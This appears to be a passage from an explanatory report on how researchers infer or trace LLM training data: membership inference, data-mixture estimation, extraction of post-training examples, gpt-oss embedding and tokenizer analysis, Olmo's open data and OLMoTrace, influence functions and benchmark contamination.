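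Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, went further with Olmo 2. They threw out any supposedly unseen text that shared many runs of 13 tokens with the training data, then chose seen texts that matched the remaining ones in vocabulary and, where they could, in date and quality. The 15 methods that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.58 at telling seen texts from unseen ones. Zlib, one of the simplest, scored highest at 0.68.

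The type of text made far more difference than the method. The better methods averaged 0.50 for scientific papers and 0.57 for web pages about mathematics, but 0.88 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On GSM8K, Zlib was nearly perfect for the 32-billion-parameter models. Repetition in the training data did not explain the difference, since the sampled general web pages appeared nine times each on average and were still much harder to detect. A tester therefore has a fair chance of showing that a developer trained on a known maths set, but very little chance of showing that it trained on a particular newspaper article.

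Repeating the tests without matching the texts changed the AUCs by as much as 0.42, in unpredictable directions. For the maths web pages, mismatched samples raised the simplest method's score by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. A mismatch can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

The tests may have been too weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tried one of the strongest known methods, which compares the model under test with many reference models. Some reference models are trained on the text in question and others are not, so the tester can see what difference the text makes. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The method clearly beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7 under ordinary training conditions.

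This is probably partly because a model usually sees each text only once or a few times among a huge number of others. When Hayes and colleagues halved the dataset and trained a small model on it twice, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. They also found no correlation between the texts this method detects and the texts researchers can extract, so one test cannot replace the other. The method is also of limited use against a secretive developer, because the tester has to train the reference models on similar data.

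### Three attempts to recover a dataset

A researcher may be more interested in the whole dataset than in a single text. Three groups have tried to recover a property of a training dataset from weights, and each relied on something beyond the released model.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for public texts that could replace the unknown fine-tuning data. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated the data mixture, meaning the proportions of different categories in the data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the post-training examples themselves.

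| Goal | What it needs besides the released weights | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute for the fine-tuning data | The base model, details of how the developer ran the training, and a large collection of candidate texts | Llama 3.2 3B |
| The data mixture | The base model and labelled samples from every category; for the best version, also dozens of models trained on known mixtures | GPT-2 Small |
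| Post-training examples | The format in which the developer marked turns of conversation; to confirm a match, the true dataset | Olmo 2 13B |

**Substitute data.** Fine-tuning moves a model's weights from one position to another, and an outsider who has both the base model and the finished one can calculate the direction of that move. Training on any single text would also push the weights in some direction. Morris and colleagues calculated this push for each candidate text, then built up a set whose combined push pointed from the base model towards the finished one. If u(x) is the push from text x, the program looks for a set of texts with a high value of

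Σ u(x) · (finished weights − base weights)

where the dot measures how far the two directions agree. Simply taking the texts with the highest individual scores worked badly, because they were too similar to each other. The program therefore adds one text at a time and takes account of those it has already chosen.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to sort AG News articles into four topics. They then chose 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and used the fine-tuned model to supply the topic labels. A new model trained on the chosen passages sorted 80% of news articles correctly, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the actual training data. On film reviews, the gain over random selection was smaller, from 55% to 64%, and the actual training data gave 81%.

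They also tested models that write text, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. For Llama 3.2 3B, random texts gave a perplexity of 3.31, the texts chosen by the full method 2.30 and the true data 2.01. A simpler rule, picking the texts with the lowest perplexity, gave 2.76. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the simple rule scored 2.63 and the full method 2.61, so the extra calculation made almost no difference.

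The chosen texts were hardly more like the true data than random ones. On a measure of distance in meaning, the chosen Wikipedia passages were 1.07 from the AG News articles and random passages were 1.11. When the researchers replaced the chosen texts with genuine AG News articles, the distance fell to 0.685. The method finds texts that do a similar job, which may be enough for someone who wants to build a similar classifier, but it doesn't tell a journalist whose articles the developer used. The exception is when the candidates include the true data. As the researchers added more of the true data to the pool, the chosen set became more similar to it, so the method might help to locate a leaked dataset.

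**Data mixtures.** WARP begins with the same two sets of weights. Huang and colleagues blended them in 15 ratios to approximate the checkpoints that developers rarely release. For each blend, they measured how strongly sample texts from each category would push the weights towards the finished model. A category that made up a large part of the fine-tuning data should push harder. A small neural network then converts these measurements into an estimate of each category's share of the data.

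The researchers tested this on BERT and GPT-2 Small, two small models from before 2020. They used four collections of short texts, and the "domains" in the mixture were the labels within a collection, such as the star ratings of Yelp reviews. For each collection, they made 40 fine-tuning sets of 5,000 texts in known proportions. They then measured the mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and true shares. If the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the estimates are 40%, 35% and 25%, the gaps are 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, so the error is about 6.7 points, or 0.067.

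| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference on each sample, added up by category | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP without training on known mixtures | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, best version | 0.046 | 0.104 |

Averaged over the four collections, the best version's error was about a quarter lower than the strongest baseline's on each model. But on two of the four, for both BERT and GPT-2, adding up membership scores was more accurate than WARP. The error of 0.046 also depends on training the small network on 32 other models, which were fine-tuned on known mixtures of the same categories. An outsider would first have to guess the right categories and get samples of each. If they left out a source the developer had used, the estimated shares would still add up to 100%, so the total would not reveal the omission.

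**Post-training examples.** Chat models are post-trained on conversations with special markers around each turn. Barbero and colleagues gave Olmo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generated a user's question and usually an answer, in the style of its post-training data. They did this a million times, then searched the 939,000 examples in one of Olmo's published post-training sets for the closest match to each output.

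Almost none of the outputs closely matched an example when the researchers compared the texts letter by letter. They argue that this comparison misses most of what the model has memorised. In one case Olmo reproduced a maths problem and its worked solution but changed the incorrect options in the multiple-choice list, and the letter-by-letter similarity was only 0.70. The researchers therefore used an embedding model, which represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers, and counted an output as memorised if its similarity to an example on this measure was 0.95 or more. They estimate that letter-by-letter matching undercounts memorisation at least tenfold.

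The researchers set the 0.95 threshold by looking at examples, and it accepts some loose matches. For example, Olmo wrote a problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall and had grown more than her brother. In the training example, she was 55 inches tall and had grown more than her sister. The model has clearly picked up the pattern of the problem, but school maths problems are similar, and some outputs would probably resemble one of 939,000 examples by chance. The main comparison was with a prompt that left out the user marker, which lowered the average similarity from 0.892 to 0.857. A better check would be to compare the outputs with similar problems that Olmo had never seen, as Cooper and colleagues did for books.

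The extracted text was useful for training another model. The researchers cleaned it up with Google's Gemini 2.5 and fine-tuned Olmo 2 7B on about 930,000 of the resulting examples. Compared with a model trained on the original data, the new model scored higher on the GSM8K maths test (78% against 74%), the same on a test of general knowledge (61%), lower on harder maths (17% against 21%) and much lower on following precise instructions (50% against 66%). Gemini's filtering of the examples may explain some of the new model's success.

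Barbero and colleagues also found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, reproduced some training questions word for word. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly teach the model to repeat the question.

The researchers could confirm all of these matches because the developers had published the data. They tried the same method on Qwen2.5 7B, whose post-training data are not public, and got questions about Python and algebra that look like training examples, but no outsider can check which of them are.

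### From small models to large ones

Larger models generally memorise more of the books they are trained on. Llama 3.1 8B reproduces far less of most books than the 70B version, so a test on a small model will usually understate what a larger one trained on the same data has memorised. Particular books can be exceptions. For example, Pythia 12B reproduces slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B does at the 50% level.

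Membership inference does not improve as steadily with model size. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the average AUC rose from 0.56 for the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 to 0.60 at 13 billion, and then only to 0.61 at 32 billion. Hayes and colleagues found no steady trend in smaller models, where their strong method reached 0.70 at 85 million parameters and 0.55 at 489 million. Size alone seems unlikely to make ordinary web text easy to detect, although nobody has run these controlled tests on the largest open-weight models, mostly because their developers do not publish the data needed to check the answers.

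The results on substitute data and mixtures are much harder to extend. Huang and colleagues say they do not know whether blending two sets of weights is a good stand-in for training in several stages with different aims, or how well WARP would work with dozens of complicated categories. Olmo 2's post-training had three stages and more than 1.3 million examples, compared with WARP's single stage and 5,000 examples. Morris and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1 as the kind of release their method is meant for, since DeepSeek also published its base model, but they did not test the method on it.

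Both methods also apply only to fine-tuning. To use them on pretraining, an outsider would need the model's initial random weights, which developers seldom publish, and would have to explain a change produced by trillions of tokens instead of a few thousand examples. To learn about pretraining data, researchers have had to look for other clues, such as the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

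## OpenAI's gpt-oss: what weights and tokenizer revealed about undisclosed data

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in detail, down to the number of attention heads in each layer, but it covers the training data in a few sentences:

- **Pretraining:** trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and a knowledge cutoff of June 2024.
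- **Filtering:** OpenAI removed harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, by reusing filters from GPT-4o.
- **Post-training:** problems from "coding, math, science, and more", with reinforcement learning similar to that for its o3 model.

The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), adds that the text was mostly English. Neither document names a source or gives the proportions of the data mixture, so a newspaper publisher could not tell from them whether OpenAI had used the publisher's archive.

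### The sizes of the embeddings

In September 2025 Lennart Finke published an analysis of what the released gpt-oss files reveal about the model's training data. He began with the embedding matrix. A language model receives text as a series of token numbers and looks up each one in this table. The gpt-oss table has 201,088 rows, one per token, with 2,880 numbers in each. Finke measured the size of every row by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. A row containing only 3 and 4 would have a norm of 5.

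Training changes a token's row when the token appears in the text. Most training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, so the row of a token that never appears should get smaller. Finke found about 936 rows with sizes of around 2, while the largest were above 200. The small rows belonged to reserved special tokens, some single bytes and one strange byte sequence. He concluded that these tokens had probably never occurred in training.

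The largest English rows belonged to tokens such as "accordingly", "code" and "Moreover", which are common or typical of written reasoning. Finke suggested that training on coding problems might have come last, but he could not check this. The largest rows outside the basic Latin characters belonged to much odder tokens, including words in Abkhaz (a language of the Caucasus), the name of a Bangkok district with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, and many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites.

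A reader of the analysis objected that many factors affect the size of an embedding, and pointed out that the weight-decay explanation fails if the model uses the same matrix for reading tokens and for predicting them. The parameter count in the model card implies that the model uses two separate matrices. The card lists 1.16 billion parameters for the two jobs together, and one matrix of 201,088 × 2,880 has only 0.58 billion. But OpenAI does not disclose how it applied weight decay, so the explanation for the small rows is plausible but remains a guess.

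The large rows are harder to interpret. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many tokens with large rows in GPT-2's output matrix are rare. Some are glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds groups of objectionable words in a small Qwen model and takes their prominence in the weights as a sign that they were too common in the training data. The two papers measure different things in different models, but together they show why a large row is a reason to examine a token but doesn't measure how often it occurred.

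### Which tokens the models recognise

Finke therefore asked the models about the odd tokens. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". He then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings and asked the two gpt-oss models, GPT-5 and two smaller versions of GPT-5 to translate each one and name its language. He repeated this four times per model.

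OpenAI's models receive the whole phrase as a single number, such as 162657, so they cannot work out its meaning from its characters, as a Chinese reader usually can with an unfamiliar phrase. A model that translates the phrase correctly must have learned the number's meaning during training. As a control, Finke put the same questions to Anthropic's Claude 4, which always answered correctly. OpenAI's models therefore probably failed because of the tokens, not because the Chinese was difficult.

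The published results cover 49 tokens. GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 of them, and gpt-oss-120b on 10. All five models failed every time on 11 tokens. Finke concluded that the recognised phrases had been in the training data and that the others probably had not.

His first conclusion is well supported, since a model is unlikely to get the meaning of an arbitrary number right four times in a row by chance. The result is much clearer than what membership inference usually gives for ordinary text, but the method only works for strings that are single tokens.

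The second conclusion is weaker, because *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the failures. Its expert panel classified 46.6% of the more than 1,600 tokens of three or more Chinese characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary as "polluted", mostly with gambling and pornography. GPT-4o could explain 88% of the normal tokens and repeat 96%, but it could explain only 44% of the polluted ones and repeat only 54%. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary has none of these tokens, repeated every phrase correctly.

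The researchers suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining but absent from the later stages of training. The model would then have learned which spam phrases appear together without learning to explain or repeat them. Their direct evidence is limited to one news page from mC4, a public web corpus, in which one gambling phrase appears 67 times. If they are right, a model can fail on a phrase that appeared many times in its training data.

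### Why the finding reached GPT-5

OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, but GPT-5 uses the same basic vocabulary as gpt-oss. OpenAI introduced this vocabulary, o200k, with GPT-4o, and for gpt-oss it only added tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. Finke could therefore find odd tokens in the gpt-oss weights and send them to GPT-5 through the API. He used the gpt-oss weights only to choose what to ask, so the evidence about GPT-5's training comes from GPT-5's answers.

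Finding the Chinese spam did not require the weights. OpenAI had already published the vocabulary, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the spam by reading through it. With the weights, Finke could skip most of that work and also spot tokens that had probably never been used in training.

### From a phrase to its source

Finke noticed that phrases the models recognised tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some hits were spam, and others were lists of phrases for content moderators to block. Across the tokens, the rank correlation between the number of hits and the number of correct answers was 0.448, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This correlation fits the idea that OpenAI trained on text from GitHub, but phrases common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere on the web too. Finke acknowledged that it does not prove where the phrases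 came from.

The same problem affects his main finding, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 and gpt-oss on phrases from adult websites. The phrases are typical of such sites, but a model could have learned them from a moderator's blocklist instead of from the sites themselves. The finding also doesn't contradict the model card, in which OpenAI reported filtering out harmful content, with an emphasis on biology, but didn't claim to have removed lottery spam.

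### How a tokenizer records its training text

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single bytes and counts every adjacent pair in a body of text. It merges the most common pair into a new token throughout the text, then counts again, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Once "th" is a token, for example, "th" and "e" may merge into "the". The finished tokenizer stores the merges in order, which gives a rough ranking of what was common in the text.

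*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4o's tokenizer, whose 52nd merge joined a semicolon to a line break. That pair must have been the most common one left at that point, which suggests that the tokenizer's training text contained a lot of computer code.

They used this fact to estimate the whole mixture. For each merge, they counted the winning pair and its rivals in sample texts from every category, such as French, code or books. The right proportions should satisfy

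Σ shareᵢ × countᵢ(winning pair) ≥ Σ shareᵢ × countᵢ(any rival pair)

where i runs over the categories. A program then looks for the shares that come closest to satisfying this for thousands of merges at once. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, it estimated that 39% of the text was in languages other than English and that 7.4% came from books. The method depends on having suitable samples. When the researchers replaced web pages with Wikipedia articles in the same languages, the squared error grew more than ten-thousandfold, although the estimates were still much better than guessing.

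These figures describe the text that OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text it used to train the model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the text behind the first Llama tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's own training data. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, and gpt-oss uses a vocabulary more than a year older than the model. The 39% estimate therefore doesn't measure how much of gpt-oss's own training text was in other languages.

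Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* that a tokenizer's training text is typically representative of the model's pretraining data, and they list several developers who used the same data for both. This assumption is reasonable for a model with a newly built tokenizer, but less so for one that reuses an existing tokenizer. Glitch tokens are usually a sign that the two datasets differ, because they occurred often enough in the tokenizer's text to enter the vocabulary but too rarely in the model's text for the model to learn them properly.

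### Testing whether a dataset shaped a tokenizer

A rights holder would want to know about a particular dataset. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, start from a simple model in which a string becomes a token if it occurs often enough:

string is in the vocabulary ⟺ count in the rest of the text + count in the dataset (if the developer used it) ≥ threshold

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 occurrences, and the village name "Quillmoor" occurs 400 times in a local newspaper's archive and 700 times in the rest of the text. The name becomes a token only if the archive is included, which brings the total to 1,100. The word "and" occurs millions of times and becomes a token either way, so its presence in the vocabulary doesn't show whether the archive was included.

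An outsider does not know the 700 or the threshold, and another website could have supplied the missing 300 mentions. The researchers therefore train up to 20 tokenizers of their own on random halves of a collection of similar websites. These tokenizers show which tokens are rare and how many rare tokens a dataset normally produces when it was not in the training text. If rare tokens normally make up 0.2% of the newspaper's archive, but make up 0.6% with the tokenizer under test, the excess suggests that the archive was in that tokenizer's training text.

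They tested this on 4,133 English-language websites. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about the size of gpt-oss's, the AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.771 for the best earlier method, from Tong and colleagues. When the researchers set the test to wrongly flag only 1% of unused websites, it correctly flagged 36.8% of the used ones. A flag would still be poor evidence in a broad search. If someone tested 1,000 websites and the developer had used 10 of them, the test would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag about 10.

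Accuracy falls with smaller vocabularies, to an AUC of 0.750 at 80,000 tokens. The tester also has to know how the developer built the tokenizer and have similar text to train on. The threshold model is a simplification, since in real BPE each merge changes the later counts, and the vocabulary has a limited number of places, so including one string can exclude another.

The test would probably be less accurate on OpenAI's tokenizer. The benchmark tokenizers were trained on so little text that about 115,000 of their 200,000 tokens had occurred fewer than 256 times, so a modest website could easily contain enough occurrences of a string to make it a token. OpenAI presumably used far more text, so a string would need more occurrences, and most single websites would have no visible effect. Large collections with distinctive vocabulary would be the easiest to detect. Jain and colleagues did not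 test any commercial tokenizer.

### Estimating how common a phrase was

The order of the vocabulary also gives a rough idea of how often each token occurred. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this to estimate that pages related to one Japanese adult film actress, whose name is a token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into a public corpus at that rate and built a tokenizer from it, her name was at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. But many different mixtures could produce a similar position. They couldn't verify the GPT-4o estimate, and when they tested their method on mC4, where they could check the answer, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted when the real share was 2.14%.

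*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, August 2026) extended the idea to any token. It found that the relation between a token's position in the vocabulary and its frequency has a similar shape across languages and subjects. Tokens at similar positions can still have quite different frequencies, so the method draws several trend lines through data from known corpora and gives more weight to the lines with more known tokens nearby.

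The method's average relative error was as low as 3% in controlled tests and just under 6% on the tokenizer of SmolLM, a small model whose training text is public. The researchers could not check the method on the tokenizers of ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek, because the developers keep the training text secret.

### What outsiders can conclude about gpt-oss

A rights holder can conclude very little. If a distinctive string from its collection is a single token and gpt-oss can translate or explain it, then OpenAI almost certainly trained the model on some text containing that string, but the text could have been a quotation or a copy on another site. If the vocabulary contains many such strings, the rights holder has reason to suspect that OpenAI used the collection to build GPT-4o's tokenizer, but not proof that it used the collection to train gpt-oss. A publisher whose articles contain only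 ordinary words would have to try extracting whole passages from the weights, and failing to extract them would not prove that OpenAI hadn't trained on the articles.

Researchers can say with some confidence that both gpt-oss and GPT-5 learned certain spam phrases, and they can repeat the gpt-oss tests on an unchanging copy of the model. With the weights, they can also alter individual embeddings and observe the effect, which would be a better test of the large rows than measuring their size. But they cannot determine what share of the training text was spam, which websites the spam came from, or whether OpenAI tried to remove it.

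The gpt-oss models can misread particular strings even in a language they handle well. OpenAI reports that the larger model scores up to 83.6% on a standard set of exam questions in Chinese, so its failure to translate a lottery slogan does not mean its Chinese is poor in general. Anyone using the models on Chinese web pages, or on text in a language as rare as Abkhaz, can test for this problem by looking for unusually long tokens in their own material and asking the model to repeat them.

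## Olmo: what can be learned when the training data is published too

Ai2 publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so outsiders can look up what researchers could only guess for gpt-oss, such as whether the training text included a particular web page. They can also change the data, restart training from partway through, and measure the effect.

### What Ai2 releases

The newest models in the family are Olmicro, a set of five small base models that Ai2 released in November 2026. They have 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a modern replacement for Pythia, whose largest model does no better than guessing on a standard exam-style test. Ai2 pretrained them on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on size. It then trained each model on 100 billion tokens of selected text and another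 100 billion to help it handle long documents. Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

Ai2's larger models belong to the Olmo 3 family. Ai2 released these models in November 2025, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and updated the family a month later as Olmo 3.1. The paper *Olmo 3* uses the term "model flow" for everything that goes into making a model, and says all of it should be public.

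| What Ai2 publishes | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data (Dolma 3, about 1.26 billion documents, and a smaller selection called Dolmino) | Search the text, and count how much came from each source instead of estimating the data mixture |
| Post-training data (Dolci) | Read the example answers, the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the problems used in reinforcement learning |
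| Code for filtering the data and training the model | Repeat a step, or check what a filter lets through |
| Checkpoints | Restart training from an intermediate point |
| Training logs and test results | Compare their own training run with Ai2's |

Ai2 counts Stanford's Marin and Switzerland's Apertus as fully open too.

### How OLMoTrace searches the training data

Ai2's website has a tool called OLMoTrace, which highlights the parts of an Olmo answer that appear word for word in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 chat model, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It works in five steps:

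1. The program finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence, begin or end partway through a word, or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches with the least common wording, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. For each of these, it retrieves up to 10 documents that contain the stretch, picking at random if there are more.
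4. It merges overlapping stretches into a single highlight, and excerpts from the same document into a single entry.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the whole answer, and colours them to show high, medium or low relevance.

The user gets the highlighted answer and a list of documents, each with a short excerpt. Most of the pretraining documents also include the address of the original web page.

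The first step is the hardest. The answers in the researchers' tests averaged 458 tokens, and an answer of that length contains about 105,000 possible stretches. To avoid scanning trillions of tokens for each one, the researchers built an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. For each word in the answer, the program looks up where the text starting at that word would fall in this order. The training text that shares the longest beginning with it is right next to that place, so one lookup finds the longest match.

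In the second step, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results. Suppose "Space" makes up one in 100,000 tokens and "Needle" one in a million. "Space Needle" then scores 10⁻¹¹. A longer phrase such as "at the end of the" might have a higher score, 10⁻⁹, because all its words are common, so the program would select "Space Needle" over it.

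### Why a match does not prove a cause

In one of the researchers' examples, Olmo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace showed 10 training documents containing the same words. A reader can open one of them and judge whether it is a reliable source. But Olmo did not necessarily learn the sentence from that document. If Ai2 had left it out, Olmo would probably have written the same thing, because the training data would still have included the other nine and probably many more that gave the fact in different words.

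In another example, Olmo calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the calculation appeared word for word in the post-training data. Olmo may have memorised the calculation, or it may have learned to do such calculations from many other examples. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of an answer, or even as evidence that the answer is true.

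OLMoTrace can also miss the true source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving only short matching fragments that many programs share. On pieces of code longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

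### Estimating the influence of a document

Data attribution tries to answer the question that OLMoTrace leaves open, which is how much a training document affected the model. The influence of a document can be defined as the change in the model's output, or in its prediction error, if the developer had trained it without that document:

influence of document z = result without z − result with z

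Training is partly random, so the comparison should be an average over several runs. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model for every document, and Olmo 2 had 3.2 billion of them. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the finished model. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

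IF(z, q) = −∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the prediction error, or loss, and q is the text whose error we want to explain, such as a test question with its answer. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the error on document z would change if each weight changed slightly, and ∇L(q) shows the same for q. The Hessian, H, describes how these gradients change as the weights move. The formula uses its inverse to convert ∇L(z) into an estimate of how the weights would shift if z counted slightly more in training, then uses ∇L(q) to estimate how that shift would change the error on q.

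Suppose a model has a single weight, the two gradients are 3 and 4, and H is 2. The influence is −(3 × 4) ÷ 2 = −6. The negative sign means that giving z more weight during training would reduce the error on q. If z is one of 1,000 training documents, removing it should increase the error by about 6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.006.

The calculation takes a lot of computation and memory for a language model. With 7 billion weights, H has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Each document's gradient also has 7 billion numbers unless they compress it. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces a free software library for data attribution, reports that many methods need an unrealistic amount of memory even for fine-tuning datasets if researchers apply them naively. Liu and colleagues considered influence functions unworkable for trillions of tokens, so they built a text search instead.

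### How reliable the estimates are

Attribution methods often disagree about which training documents mattered. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. They then used 12 methods to score 1,000 training documents per dataset. Some methods used gradients, while others used the model's internal states, similarity of meaning or shared words. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on similarity of meaning. One method's scores often predicted which of two documents another method of the same type would rank higher, but they were much worse at predicting the rankings of other types of method.

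The study doesn't show which method is right, because Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain the models without the documents. But the methods cannot all be measuring the same influence. The amount of computation needed for gradients also limited the study to models of this size, so it provides no direct evidence about the largest ones.

Removing the supposedly influential documents is a better test. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a small Pythia model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When Coalson and colleagues instead scored individual tokens and discouraged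 the model from learning roughly 2% of them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level. The influence scores were useful, but whole documents were too coarse a unit, since a mostly harmless page can contain a few toxic words.

A team at Georgia Tech studied which kinds of text helped Olmo 3 reason about people's feelings and intentions. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, the team sampled 5.68 million documents, less than 0.5% of Dolma 3, from 576 categories. They estimated each document's influence on four tests, then added up the results by category because scores for single documents were too noisy (Riedl, 2026, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*).

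Olmo's answers on SocialIQA, the test of social reasoning, relied unusually heavily on literature, customer support, question-and-answer threads and writing about social life. The other three tests relied more on explanatory writing, such as technical documentation. Even the test of social-science knowledge looked more like the science tests than like SocialIQA.

The team checked the result with unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. Olmo's SocialIQA score fell further when it unlearned the highest-scoring literature documents than when it unlearned random literature documents. This supports the finding, but retraining Olmo without those documents would be a stronger test. Matlin and colleagues, who include members of the same team, point out that unlearning can damage related knowledge and that a suppressed ability can come back.

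### Inserting new facts during training

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the training data. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted facts that Olmo could not have seen before. The Open Source Initiative cited this experiment in its case for releasing more than weights.

The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 short passages about invented people, places and events, such as the fortieth government of Mars. For each passage they prepared 15 incomplete sentences, 1,800 in all. Five came word for word from the passage, five expressed its facts in different words, and five required the model to combine facts from several sentences. They measured learning by the probability the model gave to the correct ending.

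They then resumed pretraining early Olmo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from checkpoints that Ai2 had saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They used the original training data but replaced a small part of it with the invented passages. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in different wording, with 100 training steps between repetitions. Training then continued as normal.

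The probability of the correct endings jumped soon after the model saw a passage and then fell again as it trained on other text. Each repetition added another jump, so the model learned a fact by gaining a little more each time than it had lost since the last time. The researchers found that forgetting roughly followed a simple rule:

share of the gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ = a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

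where the steps count from the peak after the last repetition. The model therefore loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. A larger value of a means faster forgetting. For the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, a was 0.25 for word-for-word sentences from identical passages and 0.21 for those from reworded passages.

Rewording slowed forgetting in seven of the nine comparisons across the three checkpoints. It made no difference in one, and in the other, which tested combining facts at the latest checkpoint, forgetting was faster. Identical passages produced a bigger initial gain, but the two groups were at a similar level when measurements ended at 2,000 steps.

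The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each passage than the smaller one, but a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens was no better at picking up a new fact than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that more training data helps mainly because more facts appear often enough for the model to retain them. If a fact is so rare that the model forgets it completely between appearances, the model may never learn it, however long it trains. This would explain why models are bad at obscure facts, but the researchers inferred it from the forgetting rates and did not test it over a full training run.

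The researchers chose Olmo because Ai2 had published its checkpoints, the order of its training data and the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that calculates how to adjust the weights. Someone with only the final weights could teach the model facts about Mars by fine-tuning it, but couldn't measure how fast it would have forgotten them during its original training.

### Finding test questions in the training data

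Public data also help outsiders check a developer's test scores. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may partly reflect memorization. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data for questions from four tests. At least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in data that Ai2 had used for reinforcement learning. Ai2 has since corrected the mistake.

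The researchers also looked for questions that asked for the same thing in different words. They used an embedding model to find the training examples closest in meaning to each question, then used Google's Gemini models to judge whether solving the example would be enough to solve the question. They report finding at least one sufficient example for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

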